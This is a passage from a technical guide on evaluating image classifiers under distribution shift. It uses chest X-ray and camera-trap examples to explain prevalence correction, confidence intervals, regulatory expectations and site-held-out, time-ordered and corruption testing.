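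The causal direction limits which corrections can work. If the disease causes the image and only its prevalence changes, the team can adjust the classifier using an estimate of the new prevalence. If the two hospitals label the same image differently (concept shift), Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without further assumptions, and the hospitals may have to align their labelling rules or relabel some images. A simple adjustment also can't help if the disease itself looks different in the body, which they call manifestation shift. For example, the new hospital's outpatients might come in earlier, when pneumonia is fainter on an X-ray.

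In the camera-trap case, the animal causes the image and a volunteer then labels the image. The label can be treated as the animal's true species as long as volunteers nearly always recognise a muntjac. They may not recognise one in a dark or blurred image, and a new camera could then change the volunteers' labels as well as the classifier's answers.

The way people selected the training images can also create a mismatch, even when the camera and the population stay the same. Castro and colleagues describe a set of skin images with biopsy results. Doctors order a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, so the set does not represent pigmented lesions in general. Similarly, if volunteers at the first reserve deleted blurred photographs, the training set will lack the kind of blurred images that the classifier will receive at the new reserve.

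### Choosing a metric when prevalence changes

Sensitivity and specificity describe performance within each class, so a change in prevalence alone leaves them as they were. But the hospital's staff see a list of flagged X-rays, and what matters to them is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged images that really are positive. Write π for the prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. True positives make up a share Se × π of all images, and false positives make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − π), so

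PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)].

With Se and Sp both at 0.90, every 1,000 images divide as follows.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Images flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 180 (18%) | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 108 (10.8%) | 8.3% |

At the original hospital, half the flagged X-rays show pneumonia. At the new one, only one in twelve does, although the classifier works as before. Overall accuracy does not reflect this drop, because it is 90% at both hospitals. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate at the new hospital, because only 1% of X-rays there show pneumonia.

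Whether a PPV of 8.3% is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The new hospital would get 11 false alarms for every case found. If its staff would otherwise treat every X-ray as negative, the classifier does more good than harm only if missing a case is more than 11 times as bad as raising a false alarm. At the original hospital, the classifier did more good than harm as long as missing a case was worse than raising a false alarm.

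The same arithmetic distorts a wildlife survey. Muntjac images are ten times rarer at the new reserve, but the share of flagged images falls only from 18% to 10.8%. An analyst who compared the flagged totals would report 40% fewer muntjac images when the real difference is 90%. If q is the share of images flagged, then q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π), and solving for π gives the corrected prevalence:

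π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Here it correctly gives (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 10% and (0.108 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 1%. Multiplying either percentage by the number of images gives the corrected count of images showing muntjac, which is not a count of animals because one deer can walk past a camera many times.

The correction relies on knowing the sensitivity and specificity at the new reserve, and when the animal is rare, a small error in specificity makes the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the specificity there is 0.89 but the analyst still uses 0.90. The classifier flags 11.8% of images, and the formula gives a muntjac prevalence of 2.2%, more than twice the true figure. If the specificity has instead risen to 0.91, the formula gives a negative prevalence.

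### Prevalence shift in 30 medical tasks

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the harm from ignoring prevalence. They trained networks for 30 medical classification tasks on public data that included endoscopy, MRI, X-ray and microscopy images. For each task, they first tested the network on a set with equal numbers of images in every class. They then drew new test sets from held-out images, making the most common class up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

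The networks' probabilities became less reliable as the class mix moved away from the balanced set. If a classifier is calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the images given a probability of 0.8 are positive. Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method that divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, did not correct for the shift. Godau and colleagues added an adjustable offset for each class and fitted the method on development images, weighting each class by its expected prevalence at the new site divided by its prevalence in those images. This kept the calibration error close to zero across the whole range of class mixes.

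For a calibrated classifier with two classes, Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds of disease are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The corrected odds for an image are the classifier's odds multiplied by the new prevalence odds and divided by the old ones. A fall in prevalence from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11, so an X-ray that scored 0.50 at the old hospital should score about 0.083 at the new one.

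Thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to sets with a different class mix. In the 24 tasks with two classes, recalibrating and then choosing the more probable class cut the error rate by an average of 25% in relative terms. For a rare disease, however, a lower error rate may simply mean fewer false alarms and more missed cases. Godau and colleagues therefore favour a metric called expected cost, which lets users weight the errors. For two classes it is

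EC = π × C₁ × (1 − Se) + (1 − π) × C₂ × (1 − Sp),

where C₁ is the cost of a missed case and C₂ that of a false alarm. The hospital would calculate it with its own prevalence of 1%. The formula also implies a threshold: if the probabilities are calibrated, the cheapest policy is to flag an image when its probability of disease exceeds C₂ / (C₁ + C₂). If a missed pneumonia is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, that is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

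Several popular metrics were poor predictors of performance on the shifted sets. Without recalibration, accuracy on those sets differed from accuracy on the balanced set by up to 0.18. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with PPV, differed by up to 0.46. With recalibration, the largest gap in F1 shrank to 0.35, but the largest gap in accuracy grew to 0.41, probably because a model adjusted to one class mix behaves differently on another. Recalibration can therefore improve decisions at the new site without making the old score a reliable estimate of performance there. Expected cost, calculated with the new prevalence, gave reliable estimates throughout. AUC was also stable, though it ignores the threshold.

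Few researchers take these steps. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers that used the same datasets and found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not report how scores were turned into decisions.

The experiment changed only the class mix, by resampling images from the same sources. It shows that the corrections work when only prevalence changes, even if the estimate of the new prevalence is slightly wrong. The new hospital also has a different scanner and different patients, and if its pneumonia cases are harder to see, reweighting will not restore the lost sensitivity. Godau and colleagues consider validation on data from the new site indispensable.

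### How many labelled images to collect

A test on a few images can produce a good score by luck. If the classifier finds 90 of 100 positive images, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be several points higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a measured proportion p from n independent images, its 95% limits are

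[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a classifier detects 90 of 100 positive images, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 83% to 94%. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample would need about 10,000 images to contain 100 positives. The other 9,900 or so would be negatives, enough to measure specificity to within about 0.6 percentage points, so test sets almost always have too few positives rather than too few negatives.

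The FDA's draft guidance recommends judging a study by its confidence limits, because a single measured value doesn't show how much the result could vary by chance. Suppose the hospital requires a lower limit of at least 85% for sensitivity. A classifier that found 90 of 100 cases would fail, while one that found 180 of 200 would just pass, with a lower limit of 85.1%. Even with 200 cases, a classifier whose true sensitivity is 90% would find fewer than 180 of them, and so fail, nearly half the time. To give that classifier an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need roughly 360 cases, or 36,000 X-rays in a random sample.

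Few hospitals could label that many. A hospital can label fewer images by measuring sensitivity on confirmed pneumonia cases from its own scanner and specificity on a separate random sample of X-rays without pneumonia, then calculating the PPV from these and the expected prevalence. The confirmed cases must include faint and early ones, or the sensitivity estimate will be too high. Labelling only the images that the classifier flags would take even less work, but it measures the PPV and not the sensitivity, because nobody checks the unflagged images for missed cases.

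All these figures assume independent images. Photographs from one camera share a background and often show the same animal seconds apart, so the classifier tends to get them right or wrong together. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of images per camera and ρ measures how alike the results from one camera are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative. For 5,400 images at 50 per camera, with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the set is worth about 500 independent images. If the classifier gets 90% of them right, the 95% interval is about 87% to 92%, where a naive calculation would give 89% to 91%.

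Labelling more images from the same cameras barely helps. These 5,400 images come from 108 cameras, so however many more the volunteers label, the set will be equivalent to at most 108 / 0.2 = 540 independent images. If the 5,400 images came from 540 cameras, ten from each, they would be equivalent to about 1,900 independent images. For sensitivity, the calculation should use only the images that show muntjac, which may come from just a few cameras.

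X-rays from the same patient are correlated, and the FDA warns that ignoring this correlation can make confidence intervals too narrow. One remedy it names is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on randomly redrawn samples. The analyst should redraw whole patients, so that each patient's images stay together.

### What regulators require of medical classifiers

In the United States, the X-ray classifier would be a medical device. The law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but not software intended to analyse a medical image, as Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains. The manufacturer therefore has to satisfy the FDA before selling the classifier.

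The FDA issued its draft guidance on such devices on 7 January 2025 and had not finalised it by early October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported at that time that finalising the guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, which manufacturers can depart from if they meet the legal requirements in another way.

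Several of the recommendations in the FDA draft deal directly with drift:

- Test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.
- Manufacturers should show that the test data represent the intended patients and imaging equipment, and should report results separately by site and by equipment such as camera brand.
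- Where the risk justifies it, they should test robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in the images and conditions of use.
- They should fix the criteria for success, the sample size and the analysis plan before the study begins, and should not adjust the model in light of the test results.

The draft contains no general pass mark. Manufacturers propose their own performance goals and justify them clinically, for instance with earlier studies. The FDA also wants the device compared with an alternative, such as a clinician or the standard of care, on the same patients, because one set of cases may be easier than another. For devices that help doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which measures how well doctors perform with and without the software.

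A manufacturer could follow all of this and still have no data from the new hospital's scanner. The FDA acknowledges that testing before a device goes on sale may not control every risk, because the places where people use it change. But it generally doesn't require a plan for monitoring performance after sale in a 510(k), the most common type of application, which relies on similarity to a device already on the market. The hospital should ask the manufacturer for results on its own scanner model and treat a missing result as a gap in the evidence.

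The EU AI Act will impose binding duties on high-risk systems, including AI that is a medical device needing outside assessment under the EU's device rules, or a safety component of such a device. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 10 requires training and test data to reflect the geographical and other settings in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Like the FDA draft, the Act sets no numerical threshold.

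These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until then, existing device rules still require manufacturers to show that a classifier is safe and performs as intended.

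### Who sets the standard for wildlife surveys

No regulator appears to approve wildlife classifiers before use, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include wildlife monitoring. Approval is therefore up to whoever commissions the survey or relies on its results, such as the reserve's managers, a funder or a government agency that compiles national figures. They can work out a pass mark from the decision the counts will inform.

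Suppose the reserve's managers want to detect a 30% fall in muntjac images from one year to the next. If they relied on corrected counts alone, at a prevalence of 1%, they would have to know the specificity to within about 0.16 percentage points to keep the estimate within a fifth of its true value. Measuring it that precisely would take more than 130,000 independent images without muntjac.

Having people check every flagged image is far easier. They look at about 108 of every 1,000 images and keep the nine or so that show muntjac, which removes the false positives. The managers then divide the confirmed total by the sensitivity to allow for missed animals. The remaining danger is a change in sensitivity. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.72 because the summer foliage is thicker, the confirmed total drops by 20% with no change in the number of muntjac.

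The managers might therefore require the whole 95% interval for sensitivity at the new reserve to lie above 80%. If they had assumed a sensitivity of 90% and the true value was 80%, one year's count would be about 11% too low, well short of the 30% fall they want to detect. The classifier would pass if it found 90 of 100 independent muntjac images. If the muntjac images came in groups of five per camera, with ρ = 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8, and volunteers would need about 180 muntjac images for the same precision, or about 18,000 images in all. Because foliage could lower the sensitivity, a sample from winter alone would not be enough.

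## Testing on images from other sites, devices and periods

Once the pass mark is fixed, the hospital or reserve needs images to test the classifier on. Catalogue testing uses labelled real images collected at other sites, on other devices or in other periods. These images are highly realistic because they all came from working scanners or cameras, but they cover only conditions that somebody has already recorded and labelled.

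### Holding out whole sites

The tester groups the images by what they expect to change, such as the hospital, scanner model, camera location or year, and assigns each whole group to training, tuning or testing. Splitting individual images at random would put images from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so the score would measure performance only on hospitals the classifier had already seen. The test groups should differ from the training groups in the same way the deployment site will. For example, if a classifier will be used at a reserve in a new county, testing it on another camera in the original wood reveals little, because that camera photographs similar trees and often the same deer.

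If the classifier is finished, the tester runs it on images from every site in the catalogue that supplied no training images. A developer who can still retrain often uses leave-one-site-out testing, which means training on all sites but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each site. With five hospitals, this produces five classifiers and five scores. The scores describe the training method rather than the classifier the developer ships, which is usually trained on all five hospitals and so has not been tested at an unfamiliar one.

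Leakage occurs when information about the test images gets into training, most often because the same patient or burst of photographs appears in both sets. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes an unusually thorough check for a British camera-trap classifier. Fergus linked two images if their filenames indicated the same capture event, or if a neural network's numerical summaries of them were nearly identical. He also linked images with closely matching digital fingerprints if their summaries were similar. He then put each chain of linked images into a single split. Even so, 16–18% of the held-out images had the same camera framing as a training image, so the classifier was still tested partly on familiar sites.

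Images from a separate source can overlap with the training data too. Fergus took his external test set from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project, and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 images (4.8%) were exact copies of images in his own archive. He removed every photo sequence that contained a copy, which left 20,212 images. He compared the files byte by byte, a method that misses resized or re-saved copies. In medicine, testers should also compare patient identifiers across hospitals, since patients move between them. Overlap is harder to rule out with foundation models, because their pre-training data may have included a public test set.

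Sites also differ in how common each class is, and this alone can move a score. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of deer and 60% of hares at every site. Its accuracy is 91.5% where deer make up 90% of the images and 77.5% where they make up half. To remove this effect, the tester can draw equal numbers of images per class at each site. Alternatively, the tester can measure accuracy within each class and weight it by the mix expected in use:

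expected accuracy = Σ꜀ π(c) × R(c),

where π(c) is the expected share of class c at the deployment site and R(c) is the share of class-c images that the classifier gets right at the test site. The result is only as good as the estimates of R(c), and three photographs of a rare species cannot supply a useful one.

### Reporting each site

The tester should report each site's results separately. The invented results below are for the pneumonia classifier from the earlier example, run at one fixed threshold.

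| Hospital | Pneumonia cases | Cases found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| B | 300 | 279 | 93% |
| C | 150 | 138 | 92% |
| D | 100 | 91 | 91% |
| E | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All cases pooled | 1,000 | 918 | 91.8% |

The classifier misses 20 of the 50 cases at hospital E, a sensitivity of 60%, yet both overall measures clear a pass mark of 85%. The pooled sensitivity has a lower confidence limit of about 90%, and averaging the five hospitals equally gives 86.2%. Because E supplies only a twentieth of the cases, its poor result lowers the pooled figure by less than two percentage points. If E is the only hospital with the scanner that the new hospital owns, the new hospital should plan for a sensitivity of 60%.

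The worst score also needs a confidence interval, because the lowest of many noisy scores is low partly by chance. If a classifier had a true sensitivity of 90% at each of 20 hospitals, and each hospital supplied 50 cases, the worst hospital would typically score about 82%. The interval for hospital E runs from about 46% to 72%, so chance does not plausibly explain its low score.

### WILDS

*WILDS* (2020), by Koh and colleagues, is the best-known public catalogue and brings together ten datasets with realistic changes of setting. Two of them became standard tests for image classifiers. Camelyon17-WILDS contains images of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the classifier must decide whether each patch contains tumour. iWildCam2020-WILDS contains camera-trap photographs of 182 species, with more than 200 cameras in the training set and different cameras in the test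 set. Developers choose model settings using a third group of sites, so the test sites don't influence those choices.

The table shows the scores of ordinary networks in the original paper and includes two of the environmental datasets. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over species, with each species weighted equally, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
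|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue, by hospital) | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam (animals, by camera) | Macro-F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW (satellite images, by year and region) | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| GlobalWheat (wheat heads, by country) | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |

Half the Camelyon17 patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. The networks lost more than half of their advantage over guessing at the new hospital. These losses are not typical, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell a lot and left out others on which it did not.

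A simple comparison of scores at old and new sites can mislead because some sites are harder than others. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to detect, so a detector could score worse in a new country even if it had trained on images taken there. The solution is to test two models on the same images, one trained only on other sites and one trained on a mixture that includes some images from the test sites. The difference between their scores is the loss due to drift. The wheat and satellite figures come from this kind of comparison.

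The Camelyon17 and iWildCam figures come from the simpler comparison, which tests a single model on two sets of images. This matters little for iWildCam, because the team randomly assigned a large number of cameras to the two sets. Camelyon17 covers only five hospitals, so the test hospital's tissue could have been inherently harder to classify.

Later results make that unlikely. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a page that collects published scores, lists a best accuracy of 95.44%, from July 2024, on images from the hospital where the 2020 networks averaged 70.3%. These hospitals probably differ mainly in how they stain tissue, and developers have learned to deal with those differences. One listed method, with 92.1% accuracy, uses targeted augmentation, which alters the training images to imitate known differences like these.

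This is progress against one known type of acquisition shift, but it doesn't mean that tumour classifiers now work at any hospital. Researchers have compared methods on the same test hospital for years, and methods that happen to suit it get published. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that the usual procedure for such comparisons may leak information about the test data.

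Progress on wildlife images has been slower. In June 2026, the highest score on Wizwand's list for *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* was still a macro-F1 of 46.0, set in 2022 by FLYP, a way of fine-tuning models like CLIP. The same model scored about 60 on images from cameras seen in training, a gap of about 14 points, compared with 16 in the original paper. Newer models may do better without appearing on the list. A new camera changes the background, lighting, viewing angle and mix of species at once, so developers have no single cause to correct.

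### Region, placement and lighting in Japan

A low score at a new site does not show which of these changes caused it. In *SATOYAMACT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) tried to separate their effects. Their 12,642 cropped images come from three regions of Japanese satoyama, a mixture of farmland and woodland where deer, boar and macaques damage crops. About 76% are infrared images taken at night. The team trained classifiers on two regions and tested them on the third, using the five species with enough images. The table gives the accuracy of three models. Two put a simple classifier on top of a foundation model that the team left unchanged, and the third is a network that the team retrained throughout.

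| Region held out | BioCLIP, unchanged | DINOv2, unchanged | Vision transformer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mie | 83.9% | 97.5% | 88.4% |
| Wakayama | 59.3% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Shizuoka | 81.6% | 95.5% | 95.7% |

Every model scored lowest on the Wakayama images. The Mie images are photographs and the other two sets are video frames, so image type may explain part of the difference between regions. To rule this out, the team repeated the test with only the two video regions. The simple classifier trained on Wakayama scored 83.6% in Shizuoka, while the one trained on Shizuoka scored 53.1% in Wakayama. Mixing photographs with video therefore can't be the only cause of the gap.

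Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the data and that no choice of model removes it. They do not directly test whether Wakayama's images are simply harder, but another of their experiments helps to answer this. When they held out one camera placement within Wakayama at a time, such as a field, a pond or a conifer stand, the retrained network scored between 78.4% and 97.5%, compared with 72.5% when they left the whole region out of training. The network could evidently learn to recognise most of these animals from nearby cameras, so part of the gap is drift between regions.

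The placement test also shows that the choice of model can change how sites rank. With the simple BioCLIP classifier, the field scored 47.2%, the lowest of the seven placements. With the retrained network, it scored 90.7%, higher than three of the other six. Most of the retrained scores come from a single training run, but a difference of more than 40 points is far too large to attribute to the random seed. Finding out where a particular classifier fails therefore requires testing that classifier.

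The team used only sika deer images to isolate the effect of lighting. A model trained on daytime colour images recognised 63% of the deer in night-time infrared images, while one trained on infrared images recognised 75% of the deer in colour images. A survey model trained on daytime images because they are easier to label is therefore likely to perform worse at night.

The regions also differ in species, with raccoon dogs dominating in Mie and deer and boar in Wakayama, so the regional accuracies partly reflect the class mix. With Wakayama held out, the model mislabelled some hares, boar and raccoon dogs as deer, one of the two dominant species there, with a confidence of about 0.97 to 0.99.

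### British and African cameras

Fergus used the MammalWeb images to compare four classifiers. Two of them, DeepFaune-UK v1.2 and v1.3, are versions of the European classifier DeepFaune that he adapted to 28 British classes. The other two are DeepFaune v1.5.0 and SpeciesNet, Google's global classifier. Because the classifiers use different labels (DeepFaune has one label for all squirrels, for example), he scored each model once on the exact species and once at DeepFaune's coarser level. He repeated the coarser scoring on 1,850 images from the 26 contributors who had no images in his training archive.

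| Model | Exact species | Coarser labels | Coarser labels, 26 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

The adapted models did no worse on the 26 contributors' images, so there is no sign that leftover overlap had inflated their scores. On the main set, DeepFaune v1.5.0 led DeepFaune-UK v1.2 by 2.6 points on the coarser labels. Resampling whole photo sequences gives a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.3 points for that lead. Resampling whole contributors, which better approximates testing at other sites, gives −0.2 to 4.6 points. Because this second interval includes zero, a survey team choosing a model for a new site has no firm reason to prefer either for its accuracy on the coarser labels.

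DeepFaune-UK v1.2 had a macro-F1 of 0.991 on animals cropped from held-out images in the training archive, but 0.850 on the MammalWeb images with the coarser labels. Some of the drop is due to very small samples. Muntjac and red squirrel have three images each, and the model scored zero for muntjac. Without these two species, the average is about 0.91.

On the external images, DeepFaune-UK v1.2 also reported an animal in 848 of the 2,857 photographs labelled empty (29.7%), although human reviewers had missed a real animal in a few of them. The images held back for tuning could not have exposed this fault because they included no empty frames, even though camera traps often fire when no animal is present. The MammalWeb set is not perfectly independent, because Fergus had used it to choose the program that locates animals before the classifier names them.

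Training on more images of the same kind did not improve accuracy on the MammalWeb images. Classifiers trained on 4,270 cropped animals were as accurate as those trained on 42,719. A team with limited time would probably gain more by labelling images from new sites and images of easily confused species.

Testing on held-out cameras may still overestimate how well a classifier will perform in another country. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes a similar classifier for 33 African taxa, with training and validation images split by site. Its macro-F1 was 0.995 on the validation sites. Its accuracy was 90.1% on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which had supplied training images. The gap between these figures doesn't measure the drop in performance, because they are different metrics and Fergus had used the validation score to select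 the model. The results still show that a near-perfect score on held-out sites does not guarantee near-perfect accuracy in new countries.

### Testing in time order

A classifier always works on images from after its training period, and a random split ignores this. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, propose a procedure called EMDOT that restores the order:

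1. Choose a past date and pretend to deploy the classifier then.
2. Train and tune it only on data up to that date.
3. Test it on held-out patients from the latest training period and on all data from each later period.
4. Move the date forward and repeat.

Each simulated deployment produces a curve showing how performance changes as the model ages. Testers can also use the procedure to compare training on all past data with training on a recent window. In the study, the window covered four time points (years or months, depending on the dataset).

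Zhou and colleagues applied EMDOT to six sources of medical data. Models tested on random splits generally scored higher than any model that could have been deployed at the time. The worst failures were in cancer registry tables. Models for lung cancer survival came to rely on data fields that the registry introduced in 1988, and their AUC dropped when the registry removed those fields in 2003.

MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the six sources that consists of images, contains 376,204 chest X-rays from 2010 to 2018 with 14 diagnostic labels. AUC on this dataset stayed relatively stable over time, which is mildly reassuring for X-ray classifiers, but the test could easily have missed a problem. To protect patients, the dataset places each X-ray only within a three-year range. The team used the midpoint of that range as the year, which would smooth out a sudden change such as a new scanner. The AUC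 was also an average over the 14 labels, weighted by how common each is, so a drop for a rare diagnosis would barely affect it.

For these X-rays, models trained on all past data held up better over time than models trained on the recent window. The benefit probably came from having more images, because it disappeared when the team cut the older data down to the size of the window. A hospital with exact dates could run EMDOT on its own archive and mark each scanner replacement and software update on the curve. Wildlife surveys usually have exact dates, and StreamTrap's tests at fixed cameras also run in chronological order.

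### Plankton, tested by water sample

In plankton surveys, an imaging instrument photographs the organisms in a water sample, a classifier sorts the pictures, and ecologists use the totals to estimate each group's abundance. *Validation Methods for Plankton Image Classification Systems* (González, Álvarez and colleagues, 2017) argues that testers should validate by sample instead of by image, because the mix of organisms changes between samples. The tester holds out whole samples and measures the error in each sample's counts.

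As with the muntjac counts, a classifier can have high accuracy per image and still give a badly wrong total. Suppose it mistakes 5% of diatoms for ciliates and makes no other errors. In a sample with 100 of each, it counts 105 ciliates. In a sample with 2,000 diatoms and 100 ciliates, it counts 200 ciliates, twice the true number, although accuracy per image is only slightly lower, at 95.2% compared with 97.5%.

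In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) tested lake-plankton classifiers on images from separate days of deployment. Some classifiers that had done well on the original dataset did markedly worse on the new days. Plankton researchers can build a similar test with little effort by labelling a few complete samples from different seasons.

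### Accuracy on the line

Labelled images from new sites are scarce, so it helps that accuracy at familiar sites often predicts accuracy elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wide range of models and found that those with higher in-distribution accuracy were quite consistently more accurate on shifted data too. The correlation was strong for everyday photographs, FMoW satellite images and iWildCam animal images, and it held across network designs, training times and amounts of training data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier benchmark papers had found the same linear pattern.

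A model can lie exactly on the line relating accuracy at familiar cameras to accuracy at new ones and still lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose three classifiers score 80%, 85% and 90% at familiar cameras and 55%, 62% and 69% at new ones. The line through these points predicts that a fourth classifier, which scores 92% at the familiar cameras, will score about 72% at the new ones. The developer has good reason to choose the fourth, but it would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Drawing the line also requires labelled images from the new cameras. With only the familiar scores, the developer could have ranked the four classifiers but not known whether any of them was good enough.

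Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation, however, on the tissue slides in Camelyon17 and on some sets of digitally altered photographs. In the original Camelyon17 results, accuracy at the new hospital varied across repeated training runs of the same network, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A developer of a tumour classifier therefore can't assume that the candidate that performs best at the training hospitals will also perform best elsewhere.

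Models that are more accurate on the original data can even be less accurate on data from a new site. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true label, can be enough to cause this negative correlation. To fit a wrong label, a model must rely on an irrelevant feature of that image, and the same feature can mislead it at a new site. For linear classifiers, the paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error under certain conditions.

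Shortcuts can have the same effect. In the pneumonia cohorts that Zech and colleagues engineered, external AUC fell as internal AUC rose. Medical datasets often combine imperfect labels with shortcuts, so developers who use them should be slower to assume that better internal performance predicts better external performance than developers who work with everyday photographs.

### Conditions missing from the catalogue

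No labelled images exist yet from scanners that are not on the market. Time-ordered testing shows how well a classifier would have performed after past changes, but Zhou and colleagues expect such changes to recur only to some extent. Catalogues also tend to come from hospitals and projects that have the staff to label images and permission to share them, and their equipment and patients may be unusual.

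Test images may also miss some combinations of conditions. Three scanner models, two processing settings, two patient positions and two seasons make 24 combinations, and a catalogue of five hospitals may contain only a few of them. The Japanese dataset has photographs from Mie and video from Wakayama but no photographs from Wakayama, so testers can't use it to measure how a classifier would perform on Wakayama photographs.

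Rare classes are often missing as well. The MammalWeb test set covers 14 of DeepFaune-UK's 28 classes. It omits curlew, capercaillie and pine marten, which were among the reasons for building a British model. Both versions of the model labelled all three red squirrel photographs as grey squirrels, although v1.2 had separated the two species almost perfectly on its held-out images. Three pictures from one sequence are not enough to estimate an error rate, but this mistake could harm a protected animal if a trap or feeder acts on the label.

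The number of sites also limits what a clean result can establish. If a classifier passes at all n sites in a catalogue, and those sites are a random sample of the places where people might use it, the 95% upper limit on the share of places where it would fail is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A classifier that passes at all five hospitals tested could still fail at up to 45% of hospitals, at 95% confidence. If it passes at all 20 hospitals tested, that limit falls to 14%, and getting the limit below 5% requires passing at all 59 hospitals tested. Few medical catalogues include that many hospitals, and hardly any choose them at random.

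## Testing on digitally degraded images

Corruption testing, which some papers call augmentation testing, uses software to imitate some of the conditions that a catalogue lacks. The tester degrades finished, labelled images with an effect such as blur or noise and measures how far accuracy falls. For example, a nature reserve with no pictures from the camera it plans to buy can blur its existing muntjac pictures. The method covers many changes in image quality, at any strength. But the patients, animals and backgrounds stay the same, and the degraded images are only as realistic as the effect.

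### Running the test

The tester first runs the classifier on the unaltered images at its working threshold, then applies one effect at several levels of severity and runs the classifier again on each altered set. A plot of accuracy against severity shows the severity at which accuracy falls below the pass mark. Separate curves for sensitivity and specificity are more useful because they show shifts in the balance between the two, which sharpening mammograms caused in Roschewitz and colleagues' study.

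Each altered image keeps its label, so the test needs no new labelling. Comparing two versions of the same images also reduces the role of chance. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90 of 100 independent muntjac images. After blurring, it misses nine of those 90 but identifies one it had missed before, for a total of 82. The 95% interval for the drop is about 2 to 14 percentage points. If the two results came from different sets of 100 images, the interval would be about −2 to 18 points, and chance could explain the drop.

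Degrading the same image in several ways increases the number of test images but not the number of patients. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) applies seven artefacts at five settings to 380 brain scans, producing 13,300 degraded scans from only 95 cases.

### The corruption error

The standard version of the test comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, simulated snow and fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. For each one, they calculate a corruption error,

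CE = Σₛ E(s) / Σₛ E₀(s),

where E(s) is the classifier's error rate at severity s and E₀(s) is that of a baseline network, in their case AlexNet from 2012. Dividing by the baseline's errors puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. A second measure counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

relative CE = Σₛ [E(s) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E₀(s) − E₀(clean)].

The table gives invented error rates for two classifiers under motion blur.

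| Model | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 250 |
| A | 10% | 14% | 20% | 28% | 38% | 50% | 150 |
| B | 18% | 20% | 24% | 30% | 36% | 45% | 155 |

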